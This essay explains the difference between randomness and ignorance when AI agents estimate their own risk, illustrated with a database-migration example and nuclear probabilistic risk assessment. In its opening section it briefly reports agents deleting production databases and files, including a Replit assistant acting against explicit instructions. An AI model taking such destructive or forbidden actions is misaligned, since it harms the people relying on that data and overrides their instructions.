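# Separating randomness from ignorance when AI agents estimate their own risk

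## Two ways to be unsure about harm

Risk analysts divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) concerns outcomes that vary by chance, such as the next roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek word for knowledge) concerns facts that someone could find out but has not, such as whether the die is loaded. Nuclear and earthquake engineers have long used this distinction, and so do machine-learning researchers, who usually write "aleatoric". It is now relevant to AI agents because developers let them change files and databases that people depend on, and because an agent can estimate the probability that something will go wrong.

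The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast how two leading developers define it. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. For questions of harm, what the two definitions share is enough. An agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task, using tools such as a command line or a database, without a person approving each step.

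A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, and two runs of the same task can end differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 15 models attempt each task in two benchmarks five times. Where the models allowed it, they set the temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words) to zero. Agents that could solve a task still often did not solve it in all five runs. Some of the remaining variation comes from the hardware, because rounding errors and the load on a shared server can change the result of a calculation.

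Some failures do more damage than a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live one a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped a database after mistaking the live environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

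### A 1% chance of corrupting records

Suppose an agent is about to run a data-migration script, a program that moves records from one database layout to another. The agent estimates a 1% chance that the script will corrupt records. It could give this estimate in two quite different situations.

**Case R (randomness).** Each run has a 1% chance of failing, independently of every other run. For example, the script might corrupt records only when another program happens to write to the same record at the wrong moment, which occurs in one run out of a hundred. Inspecting the database beforehand would not reveal which run will fail.

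**Case I (ignorance).** There is a 1% chance that the script is incompatible with this database, perhaps because it misreads the database's date format. If so, it corrupts records on every run; otherwise, it never fails.

The probability of harm in a single run is 1% in both cases, so an agent that reports only "1%" hasn't said which case it is in. Someone who has to decide about one run and can't learn more beforehand faces the same odds either way. The difference matters when someone repeats the run or tests the script first.

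Real incidents are rarely labeled this way. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an incident that looks like case I. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another. Junctions are a fixed feature of a given machine, so an agent that mishandles them once will probably do it again on the same machine. The wiped database that Antipov reported is harder to classify. Which environment was live was a fixed fact that a check might have revealed, but another run of the same model might also have got it right unprompted. A single failure is not enough to show which case applies.

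### Frequency and degree of belief

What the 1% measures depends on the meaning of probability, which is an old dispute. Frequentists take a probability to be the share of trials in which an event happens, over a long series of trials. Subjectivists take it to be a measure of someone's confidence. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) thought that both schools were right but were using one word for two different ideas. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Nuclear risk analysts still use their vocabulary.

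If the agent ran the script on ten thousand copies of this database, about a hundred would end up corrupted in case R, so the 1% is a frequency. In case I, either none of the copies or all of them would be corrupted. No series of trials on this database could produce a rate of 1%, so in case I the figure describes the agent's confidence rather than the script's behavior.

Even in case R, the trials have to be imaginary, because a migration may happen only once, and an event with one trial has an actual frequency of either 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this the problem of the single case. For example, a coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either always or never, whatever its bias. The frequency also depends on which trials we count. If one database in a hundred of this general type is incompatible with the script, then the 1% in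 case I is a frequency too, but a frequency across databases. It may be a good basis for the agent's estimate, but it isn't the rate at which the script fails on the database the agent is working with.

Degrees of belief need a scale if two people are to mean the same thing by "1%". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed using bets. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the script corrupts records. Someone who would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at one cent has a 1% degree of belief that the script will corrupt records. Kaplan and Garrick offer a scale that doesn't involve money. They imagine drawing a coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. An event has a probability of 0.632 for someone who is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. On that scale, an agent in case I is as confident that the script is incompatible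 as it would be of drawing a coupon numbered 10 or less. Because the scale measures ignorance by comparing it to a random draw, the same number can express either randomness or ignorance.

For software, "degree of belief" can mean the number a system reports, or the number consistent with its choices, without implying anything about an inner life. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for such numbers before, during and after coding tasks. They define the number as the probability that an agent based on a particular model succeeds at a task, given the information available when the question is asked. That information might be only the task description, or it might include the finished code. The estimate can therefore change with the information even when the task and the agent stay the same.

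Kaplan and Garrick illustrate that dependence with an incident in Los Angeles, where somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said there was no risk in reaching in for his letters, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Case I has the same structure. A database administrator who knows the date format could put the chance of corruption at 0 or at 100% without running anything, while the agent, which doesn't know the format, reasonably says 1%. In case R the administrator has no such advantage and would also say 1%.

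### Averaging over an unknown failure rate

Someone who does not know a failure rate can still assign probabilities to the values it might take. Kaplan and Garrick introduce this idea with two questions about a coin: what is the probability of heads on the next toss, and what percentage of 10,000 tosses will be heads? A single number answers the first question, but the second needs a curve showing how much probability to put on each possible frequency of heads. They call this approach "probability of frequency" because it expresses a degree of belief about a long-run rate.

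The curves for the migration script are simple. In case R, the agent places all its belief on a single failure rate of 1%. In case I, it places 99% of its belief on a failure rate of zero and the other 1% on a failure rate of 100%.

Getting from the curve to a probability for the next run takes two steps. Start by supposing that the failure rate is some known value r. Then the degree of belief in failure on the next run should also be r. Philosophers call this the Principal Principle, after a 1980 paper by David Lewis, and it sounds too obvious to need a name, but it does have an exception. Someone with information about the outcome itself, who has already seen the coin land for instance, should go by that information and ignore the chance. An agent that has not yet run the script has no information of that kind, so the principle applies. The remaining step is the law of total probability,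 which weights each possible rate by the belief in it and adds up:

P(harm on one run) = Σ P(rate = r) × r

In case R the sum has one term, 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. In case I it has two, 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. This is the mean risk, the probability of harm after averaging over everything the assessor does not know. When the rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an integral replaces the sum. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* does this for a coin that may be unfair. It calculates the chance of a given number of heads for each possible bias, then averages those chances over the analyst's beliefs about the bias.

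Many other curves have a mean of 1%. An agent might think it equally likely that the script fails in 0.5% of runs or in 1.5% of them, which gives 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.01. In most real tasks, the agent is presumably unsure of the rate, and the outcome would still depend partly on chance if the rate were known. Cases R and I are the extremes. In case R the agent is certain of the rate, and in case I knowing the rate would be enough to tell whether the script will fail.

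As Kaplan and Garrick point out about their coin, averaging the curve gives the probability for the next toss, but nobody can recover the curve from that probability. They were wary of reducing a risk to one number because the averaging loses so much information. Whether the lost information matters depends on what someone wants to do with the number.

### Provisional definitions

Aleatory uncertainty, or randomness, comes from variation represented as chance in a given model, and no further information would remove it within that model. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, comes from missing knowledge, and more data, a better model or asking a question could reduce it. The NRC lecture illustrates both with a safety relief valve in a nuclear plant. Uncertainty about how many times the valve will operate before it fails is aleatory, while uncertainty about its true failure rate is epistemic.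 Similarly, uncertainty about which run of the script will hit a collision in case R is aleatory, and uncertainty about whether the script suits the database in case I is epistemic.

The definitions depend on the words "within that model", and the boundary between randomness and ignorance is open to dispute. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the label depend on whether the modeler sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that even a coin flip changes category once somebody measures the throw. The provisional definitions are good enough for the migration script example, which stipulates what is random and what is unknown.

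### Judging an agent's estimates

How would anyone know whether an agent's 1% is any good? Researchers check stated probabilities against results in two ways.

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated agent gives each of a thousand migrations a 1% chance of corruption, about ten should result in corruption. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by the agent's stated confidence of success, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its tasks that succeeded, and average the gaps.

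Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities rank successes above failures. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly. Suppose there are a thousand different databases to migrate and ten are incompatible with the script, so that case I holds for each one. An agent that estimates a 1% risk every time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5 because it gives the ten bad databases the same estimate as the rest. A more careful agent that reads the documentation first and estimates nearly 100% for those ten and nearly zero for the others is also calibrated, and its discrimination is 1. If the thousand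 migrations are instances of case R instead, about ten still fail, but reading the documentation no longer helps, and the careful agent's best estimate is 1% for each. Poor discrimination may therefore mean either that an agent missed information it could have found or that no such information existed.

The thousand migrations succeed about 99% of the time in both cases. As Rabanser and colleagues observe, the average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Their measure of outcome consistency distinguishes the two by taking each task's success rate p over repeated runs and computing (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the runs all end the same way and 0 when they split evenly. With enough runs to estimate p accurately, every database in case I scores 1, including the ten where the script always fails, while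 each database in case R scores 0.98², or about 0.96.

### The question for agents and evaluators

Should an agent or evaluator that faces case I act differently from one that faces case R? The agent has to choose whether to run the script, try it on a copy, ask the administrator or leave the database alone. An evaluator, who tests agents before or after release, has to decide whether an agent with a 1% chance of harm is fit for use, perhaps by thousands of people, each with their own database.

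A simple argument for treating the cases alike is that if the harm is equally bad in both and the mean risk is equal, the expected harm of one run is equal too, and it is hard to see what else should count. But in case I somebody may already know the answer, and asking could take a minute. Some people would go further and hold that not knowing the odds is itself a reason for caution, even when nobody can be asked and the script will run only once. That much stronger claim needs a separate defense, because the value of asking does not support it.

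## What counts as randomness and what as ignorance

An agent can treat randomness and ignorance differently only if someone can tell them apart. In the migration example, it was given which was which, but in real tasks it isn't. Engineers and machine-learning researchers use at least four definitions, which classify some fairly ordinary cases differently.

### Four definitions

On the physical definition, randomness belongs to the thing under study and ignorance to the person studying it. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito et al., 2026) applies this definition to engineering structures. It treats variation in material strength or wind load as a property of the structure that no amount of data will reduce, while the observer's ignorance can shrink. In practice the two mix, because engineers use limited historical records to estimate how wind loads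 vary and are therefore partly ignorant about the randomness itself.

Machine-learning researchers usually start from a prediction problem. Given inputs x, such as a database's size and age, a learning program has to predict an outcome y, such as whether a migration corrupts records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare three predictors:

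- ĥ, the predictor that the program learns from the data it has
- h*, the best predictor in the program's model class, which is the set of predictors it can produce (all straight lines, for example)
- f*, the best possible predictor from the same inputs, whatever its form

More data brings ĥ closer to h*, so the gap between them is ignorance. Even f* can make mistakes, because databases with identical inputs may have different outcomes. The inputs then determine only a probability for each outcome, written p(y | x), and the resulting errors are randomness. Researchers disagree about whether the gap between h* and f* counts as randomness or ignorance. More data will not close it, but a better model class might.

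Under the model-class definition, randomness is the error that would remain if the chosen model class had unlimited data, so it includes the gap between h* and f*. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, find this view in several papers, one of which requires all ignorance to disappear as the sample size goes to infinity. Under the best-predictor definition, randomness is only the error f* would still make, and the gap counts as ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman adopt this definition. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a simple version of the same idea, in which someone who knew p(y | x) exactly would have no ignorance about that x, even if several outcomes were still possible.

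The modeler's-choice definition comes from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who call an uncertainty aleatory if the modeler does not foresee reducing it. They defend the distinction as practical, because it shows where more data or a better model could help. Kirchhof and colleagues read them as saying that the choice is ultimately subjective, with no true division underneath. An earlier engineering paper, *On the Treatment of Uncertainties and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis*, explains how an uncertainty may change type over time or with the scale of the model.

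These four definitions are not the only ones. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought in a table. Four of the seven start by defining ignorance as the number of models that fit the data, the amount those models disagree, the distance from the training examples, or the uncertainty left after subtracting randomness. Two start by defining randomness and correspond to the model-class and best-predictor definitions. The last holds that the labels only indicate which uncertainty a practitioner intends to reduce.

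The schools can give opposite answers even in a simple example. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed the probability of some event to either 0 or 1. If ignorance means disagreement among the models the learner has not ruled out, its ignorance is as high as possible, because the two that remain make opposite predictions. If ignorance means the number of those models, the learner has almost none, because only two are left. The agent in case I is in a similar position, although it leans heavily toward a failure rate of 0. A researcher who measures ignorance by distance from the training examples would first ask how many similar databases the agent has seen.

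The word "statistical" can also confuse readers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give it as a synonym for "aleatoric", but *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against equating the two. Physicists call an uncertainty statistical if it shrinks as measurements accumulate, which randomness in the process itself does not do. If an evaluator estimates a failure rate from 300 runs, the statistical uncertainty about that rate is a form of ignorance, even if every individual failure happens by chance.

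### Three hard cases

The definitions give different results in three cases: a crack in a weld, a straight line fitted to curved data, and a language model whose output varies from run to run.

| Definition | Unmeasured copper content at one specific weld | Error of a straight line on curved data | Sampled output, seed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Ignorance | Ignorance | Ignorance, once the seed is set |
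| Model-class | Randomness, unless the model uses copper content | Randomness | Randomness, unless the model can reproduce the draw from the seed |
| Best-predictor | Randomness, unless copper content is an input | Ignorance | Randomness, unless the seed is an input |
| Modeler's-choice | Ignorance if the modeler expects to measure it | Ignorance if the modeler expects to try a curve | Ignorance if the modeler expects to learn the seed |

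In the NRC lecture's teaching example of a weld, the choice of model depends on the question, even though the metal is the same. Whether a crack spreads depends on local conditions, such as the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. If the question is about a location picked at random, the analyst can treat these conditions as varying by chance from place to place. If it is about one specific location, the copper content there is a fixed quantity that somebody could in principle measure.

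This fits poorly with the physical definition. Li and colleagues count variation in material properties as randomness in the structure, but the copper content of a finished weld no longer varies by chance. It differs across the set of welds, and the probability comes from picking one at random.

Under the best-predictor definition, what counts as randomness depends on the inputs. If the only input is a weld's age, any difference in behavior between two welds of the same age counts as randomness until someone adds copper content to the inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of data points that overlap when plotted by one measurement but separate completely when plotted by two. Adding inputs tends to reduce randomness, but it also tends to increase ignorance because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

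The same issue arises with the migration script. An evaluator who asks about databases in general can reasonably treat incompatibility as random variation, but the agent is working with one particular database, so it treats its uncertainty about compatibility as ignorance.

Kirchhof and colleagues' example of a straight line fitted to curved data shows how the model-class and best-predictor definitions differ. In the simplest version, y is exactly x², with no noise, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The straight line with the smallest average squared error is horizontal, at y = 1/3. It is off by 1/3 in the middle and by 2/3 at each end, and more data would not improve it. The model-class definition counts all of this error as randomness, even though anyone who knew the formula could predict every point exactly.

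Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a practitioner who labels an error aleatoric may not look for a better model. An agent that predicts its failures from task length alone might attribute the failures it can't predict to chance, when they follow from something it never considered.

A practical argument for the model-class definition is that people seldom know whether a better class exists. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that uncertainty about the model class is very hard to capture, let alone quantify. Researchers mostly assume this uncertainty is absent, for instance when they use neural networks flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) instead puts it under a separate type, "ontological" uncertainty, which covers doubts about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables, categories and model class.

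The remaining case is the most relevant to AI agents. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. Computers usually make the draw with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number called the seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same prompt and seed produce the same text if the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time, which it may not do on a shared server.

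The output looks random to someone who does not know the seed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* describes the general pattern, in which noise in one model becomes structure in a richer model that tracks hidden variables. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point as Henning about a coin toss. The seed is a much simpler hidden variable than the coin's physical state, because it is a single number that a computer can store and reuse.

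Even so, the only practical way to find out what the model will write with a given seed is to run it. The results for seeds 1 to 1,000 don't help predict the result for seed 1,001, because programmers design these generators to leave no usable pattern. An agent's developers could rehearse a migration on a copy of the database, then repeat it on the original with the same seed. This would work only if the copy responded exactly as the original does. It would not prevent the failures in case R, which depend on when another program writes to a record.

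If each user's run will start from a new seed, an evaluator needs to know how often runs fail across seeds. To estimate that rate, it makes sense to model the seed as random.

### The view that all uncertainty is ignorance

If the label changes this easily, there may be only one kind of uncertainty. De Finetti held this view, and several people who shaped risk analysis agreed. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, quote the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis, who wrote in a 1990 article that "there is only one kind of uncertainty stemming from our lack of knowledge". Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, wrote that at a basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty", and called attempts to divide it into types questionable.

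People have cited Apostolakis's article for quite different positions. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites it to support the claim that there are two distinct types of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues list it under the model-class definition.

Subjectivists argue that a probability always depends on what somebody knows. On this view, an analyst who calls a valve's failures random is choosing not to track the wear, temperature and impurities that lead to each one. But subjectivists then have to explain why talk of unknown failure rates works so well if a failure rate is not a real feature of the valve, a question de Finetti answered with a theorem.

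Suppose an agent is going to run the migration script many times on copies of the same database, and regards the runs as exchangeable. This means that it gives the same probability to any two sequences of results with the same number of failures, whatever their order. De Finetti proved that if the sequence could continue indefinitely, the agent's beliefs must fit the formula

P(k failures in n runs) = ∫ C(n, k) rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(r)

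C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. The part containing r is the ordinary formula for independent runs that each fail with probability r. F is a probability distribution over values of r between 0 and 1. Like the curves Kaplan and Garrick use, it shows how strongly the agent believes in each long-run failure rate r. An agent that does not assume a physical chance therefore has the same beliefs as one that assumes a chance but is unsure how large it is.

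*It's all in your head* (2026) relies on this theorem to argue that degrees of belief can describe randomness as well as ignorance. But the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of earthquake risk methods, observes that the theorem explains how to combine the two, not how to separate them in practice. The review also concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ignorance.

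Apostolakis nevertheless kept the distinction because it is convenient for studying complex systems. According to the NRC lecture, it is convenient partly because a probabilistic model lets analysts use what they understand about the underlying process, make calculations, and discuss the model's parameters with one another. For example, analysts who model valve failures as independent events at a constant rate reduce a complicated mechanism to one unknown number, the failure rate, which they can then narrow down with test data.

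Winkler was more reluctant. He thought the distinction reflected important decisions about how to structure a model and assess probabilities, what information to gather, and which assumptions to vary to see whether the results change. He welcomed anything that drew attention to those decisions, but would have preferred to discuss them directly.

Flage and colleagues raise a problem with reporting only a single degree of belief. Two assessors can give the same probability when one has reliable models and plenty of data and the other relies on strong assumptions. This may not matter when the assessor also makes the decision and so knows what the number rests on. In most risk assessments the assessor and the decision maker are different people, and Flage and colleagues want the assessor to report the background knowledge along with the probability. An AI agent that gives a user a 1% estimate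 is in the assessor's position.

### Chance in physics

Subjectivists are right that a person's probabilities depend on what that person knows. But this doesn't rule out chance in the world, just as people's different beliefs about a mountain's height don't mean it has no height. Quantum mechanics gives believers in physical chance their best example.

Half of any large sample of carbon-14 decays in about 5,730 years, but no known measurement can be used to predict which atoms will decay first. An atom that has already lasted ten thousand years is no more likely to decay tomorrow than a newly formed one. In the standard theory, there is no fact about when an atom will decay until it does, so the uncertainty doesn't come from a gap in anyone's knowledge.

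Hidden facts might still settle quantum outcomes in advance. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved, under some modest assumptions, that a theory of this kind can match the predictions of quantum mechanics only if distant events influence each other instantly. Experiments have since confirmed those predictions, which makes hidden facts unattractive but doesn't rule them out. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions that determine what happens, and Bohm accepted the instant influences. His theory also implies that nobody can ever learn the positions well enough to predict outcomes better than the standard probabilities do. If Bohm was right, the uncertainty about when an atom will decay is ignorance that nobody can reduce.

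A subjectivist can accept physical chance with little change to their view. *It's all in your head* holds that a probability expresses a rational degree of belief even when the uncertainty comes from chance. A physicist who knows the half-life of carbon-14 can then apply the Principal Principle, which sets the degree of belief equal to the known chance, so subjectivists and those who believe in physical chance will always assign the same probability.

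Relying on quantum events is a problem for risk analysis because they cover so little. Small quantum effects can grow into large ones in chaotic systems, but nobody knows how much of the variation in valve failures, wind loads or colliding database writes starts that way. If only quantum chance counts as randomness, most of the uncertainty engineers call aleatory may be ignorance.

### What the distinction depends on

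Most of the definitions treat ignorance as reducible and randomness as irreducible. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it also depends on where new data can come from.

Young's proof uses an example in which a hidden bit J is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from situation A, where every outcome is a fair coin flip unrelated to J. The learner must predict an outcome in situation B, where the outcome always equals J. Anyone who knew J would be certain of the answer, so the uncertainty is ignorance. No amount of further data from A would reduce it, though a single observation from B would remove it. This contradicts the common machine-learning definition of epistemic uncertainty as the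 part that more training data can remove.

Something similar could easily happen to an agent. Suppose it tests the migration script on staging databases (practice copies of the live one), and all of them store dates in one format, while the live database may use another. The agent would learn nothing from ten thousand successful tests about whether the script can handle the live database, but checking one of its date columns might settle the question.

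Young therefore divides ignorance into the part that more data from the same source would remove and the part that only a different source can remove. The division is not always sharp. If a small share η of the data comes from situation B, the learner will eventually find out what J is, but only after on the order of 1/η observations. When one observation in a million comes from B, a few thousand observations will almost certainly include none from B.

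New information can even turn randomness into ignorance. In another of Young's examples, J and the outcome Y are independent fair bits, so knowing J would not help predict Y. A sensor then reports whether the two bits match. Y is still just as uncertain, but now anyone who learned J could work out Y.

The boundary is even harder to draw for a chatbot that can ask questions. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the remaining uncertainty about the right answer looks irreducible given only what the user has said so far, but reducible given that the chatbot could ask a follow-up question. Applying Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's account, they say that one could call the uncertainty epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking and aleatoric afterwards, at least until it has another question to ask.

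The distinction between randomness and ignorance holds only relative to a model, a question and the information that someone can obtain. An agent that calls its 1% risk "random" tells us little unless it also says whether the risk concerns this database or databases in general, and what it could have checked.

Case I and case R differ in whether their runs are independent, as well as in reducibility. Suppose the agent in case I cannot read the database and has nobody to ask. It sees no way to reduce its uncertainty, so on the modeler's-choice definition it may call the 1% aleatory. But the runs are still not independent. If the script is incompatible with the database, every run fails, so the probability that two runs both fail is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 in case R. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that ignorance can make events depend on one another, and that an analyst who models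 it as the wrong kind of uncertainty may miss the dependence. Whichever label modelers choose, they have to keep the dependence in the model.

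## How nuclear and earthquake risk analysts keep the two apart

Severe damage to a reactor's core has happened too rarely to estimate its frequency by counting, so nuclear engineers build the estimate from smaller failures, using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, and trace the further failures needed to damage the core. A combination of failures that would damage the core, but wouldn't if any one of them were removed, is called a "minimal cut set". Engineers add up the expected frequencies of these combinations to get a good approximation of the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of such accidents per year of running one reactor.

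In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the model of the plant represents randomness, and ignorance enters through doubts about the model and its inputs. The engineers' terms can mislead outsiders. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) explains that the "probabilistic" in PRA refers only to the randomness. An extra step called "uncertainty analysis" deals with ignorance, and a PRA can leave it out.

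### From failure counts to beliefs

An emergency diesel generator has to start when a plant loses outside power. Analysts usually model chance failures by giving the generator a fixed probability p of failing each time it is needed. For events that start accidents, they generally use a Poisson model, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate.

Nobody knows p exactly, so analysts follow the "probability of frequency" convention and put a belief distribution over it. They usually start with a broad distribution and use Bayes' theorem to update it with failure counts. When they have few or no counts, they ask experts. The NRC lecture gives industry-wide counts for three types of equipment, including the diesels that plants keep for a station blackout (a loss of all alternating-current power).

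| Equipment | Failures | Demands | Share that failed | 5th to 95th percentile of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive valves | 3 | 713 | 0.42% | 0.15% to 0.99% |
| Emergency diesel generators | 214 | 75,452 | 0.28% | 0.25% to 0.32% |
| Station-blackout diesels | 12 | 419 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 4.5% |

The percentiles in the last column are not the NRC's. They come from a simple textbook calculation that starts from the Jeffreys prior, a distribution chosen to carry little information of its own. After k failures in n demands, the belief distribution over p is then

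Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½)

By the point estimates, an explosive valve is one and a half times as likely to fail as an emergency diesel. But the valve figure is based on three failures, and on these distributions there is a little over a one in five chance that the valves are more reliable than the diesels. One more valve failure would raise the valves' share by about a third of its value, compared with about half a percent for the diesels' share after one more diesel failure.

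A narrow distribution may not apply to the system being assessed. The NRC lecture warns that pooling data from many plants increases confidence in the estimate for the whole population, but not necessarily for the plant under study. Similarly, a failure rate measured across many databases may not apply to the agent's own database.

### Two loops

The next step is to find out what the beliefs about individual components imply for the whole plant. The most direct method is a nested simulation:

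1. In the outer loop, the computer draws one value for each unknown from its belief distribution.
2. In the inner loop, it holds those values fixed and simulates the plant many times, letting chance decide which components fail. This gives one core damage frequency.
3. It returns to the outer loop, draws new values and repeats the process.

After a few thousand outer draws, the analyst has a few thousand possible core damage frequencies. Each frequency describes randomness, and the spread among them shows the analyst's ignorance. For the migration script, every outer draw would give the same failure probability in case R, while in case I about one draw in 100 would give a probability of 1 and the rest would give 0.

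Reactor analysts can often skip the simulation in the inner loop. Once the outer loop has set the failure probabilities, analysts can calculate the core damage frequency directly from the minimal cut sets.

The outer loop has to draw shared unknowns only once. Suppose a system has two identical valves and fails only if both do. If the analyst estimated both failure probabilities from the same data, then whatever the true value is, it applies to both valves. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. If X is the unknown failure probability, the mean probability that both valves fail is

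E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

An analyst who draws the two values separately gets only the first term, E(X)². In the example, the mean of X is 0.0015, so separate draws give a double-failure chance of about 2.3 in a million. The correct figure is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. The variance is off by a factor of about 50.

This is a milder form of the dependence between runs in case I. It also means an analyst can't always work with averages instead of belief distributions, even if the only goal is an average. Large models have so many cut sets that analysts discard those below some tiny frequency, such as one in a billion per year. Drouin and colleagues also warn that if analysts calculate these frequencies without the correlation, they may discard combinations that belong in the model.

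The correlation is different from common-cause failure, in which one physical event, such as a flood, disables several components at once. Two valves in different buildings might have no physical cause of failure in common but still have the same unknown failure rate. Drouin and colleagues want the model to include both the correlation and common-cause failure.

### Five reactors

The best-known application of the method is a study of five American nuclear plants, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually cited by its report number, NUREG-1150. It followed accidents from the first failure through to deaths and cancers among the public. For each outer draw n, the analysts calculated

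Riskₙ = Σ fₙ(start) × Pₙ(start → plant damage) × Pₙ(plant damage → accident progression) × Pₙ(accident progression → release) × C(release)

The sum runs over every path from a starting event to a release of radioactive material. The first factor is a frequency per year, the next three are probabilities, and C is the average harm from a release of that kind. The analysts needed only about 200 outer draws because they used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly across each distribution.

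Many of the belief distributions came from expert judgment. The NRC convened seven panels of three to ten experts each to consider questions that lacked widely accepted data, such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand. Specialists first trained the experts to estimate probabilities and warned them about overconfidence. The experts also practiced on almanac questions with known answers. Because so many of the inputs were judgments, the NRC described the resulting distributions of risk as subjective too.

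C has no subscript n in the formula. The analysts treated the weather, which determines where a radioactive plume goes, as random and averaged over it. They had no time to study their ignorance about how radiation spreads and harms people, so the ranges they gave for deaths and cancers do not include it. The ranges for core damage frequency are unaffected, because that calculation stops before any release.

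For the five plants, the 95th percentile of core damage frequency was between ten and a hundred times the 5th. The median for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi was around one in a million per year, but the 95th percentile was above one in 100,000. In *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the study that compares the plants, the NRC said that reporting only the lower figure would be incomplete. It also advised against comparing plants by their means alone. Readers could be fairly confident that Grand Gulf had a lower core damage frequency than Surry or Sequoyah, but the distributions for Surry and Sequoyah overlapped so much that the difference between them meant little.

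Analysts can also use a distribution, but not a point estimate, to calculate their probability that a plant meets a regulator's limit on core damage frequency. That probability is the share of the distribution below the limit, so it is 50% when the median equals the limit.

### Parameters, models and omissions

Drouin and colleagues divide ignorance into three kinds, according to where it enters the analysis.

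**Parameter uncertainty** concerns the values of the inputs, such as the failure probability of a valve. Belief distributions represent this kind of uncertainty well.

**Model uncertainty** arises when experts have not agreed on which of several reasonable ways to represent something. They may disagree, for example, about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave once cooling stops. Analysts usually choose one model, then substitute others to see whether the conclusion changes. They could instead give each model a weight and sample from them in the outer loop, but Drouin and colleagues describe this as unusual. NUREG-1150 did include some modeling uncertainty in its distributions. The line between model and parameter uncertainty is not sharp, since changing a parameter can amount to changing the model slightly.

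Where experiments exist, analysts can measure how wrong a model tends to be. In an example from the NRC lecture, researchers tested a simple formula for how fast fire spreads along electrical cables against experimental results. They estimated that the formula's predictions needed multiplying by about 15, with a 90% range from about 4 to 57. The lecture points out that a correction that large mostly shows that the formula needs replacing. An analyst who had put a belief distribution only on the formula's inputs could easily have missed the problem.

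**Completeness uncertainty** concerns what the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, such as the ones the lecture lists: sabotage, design errors, a plant's safety culture and harmful actions that operators take by mistake. Others are things nobody has thought of.

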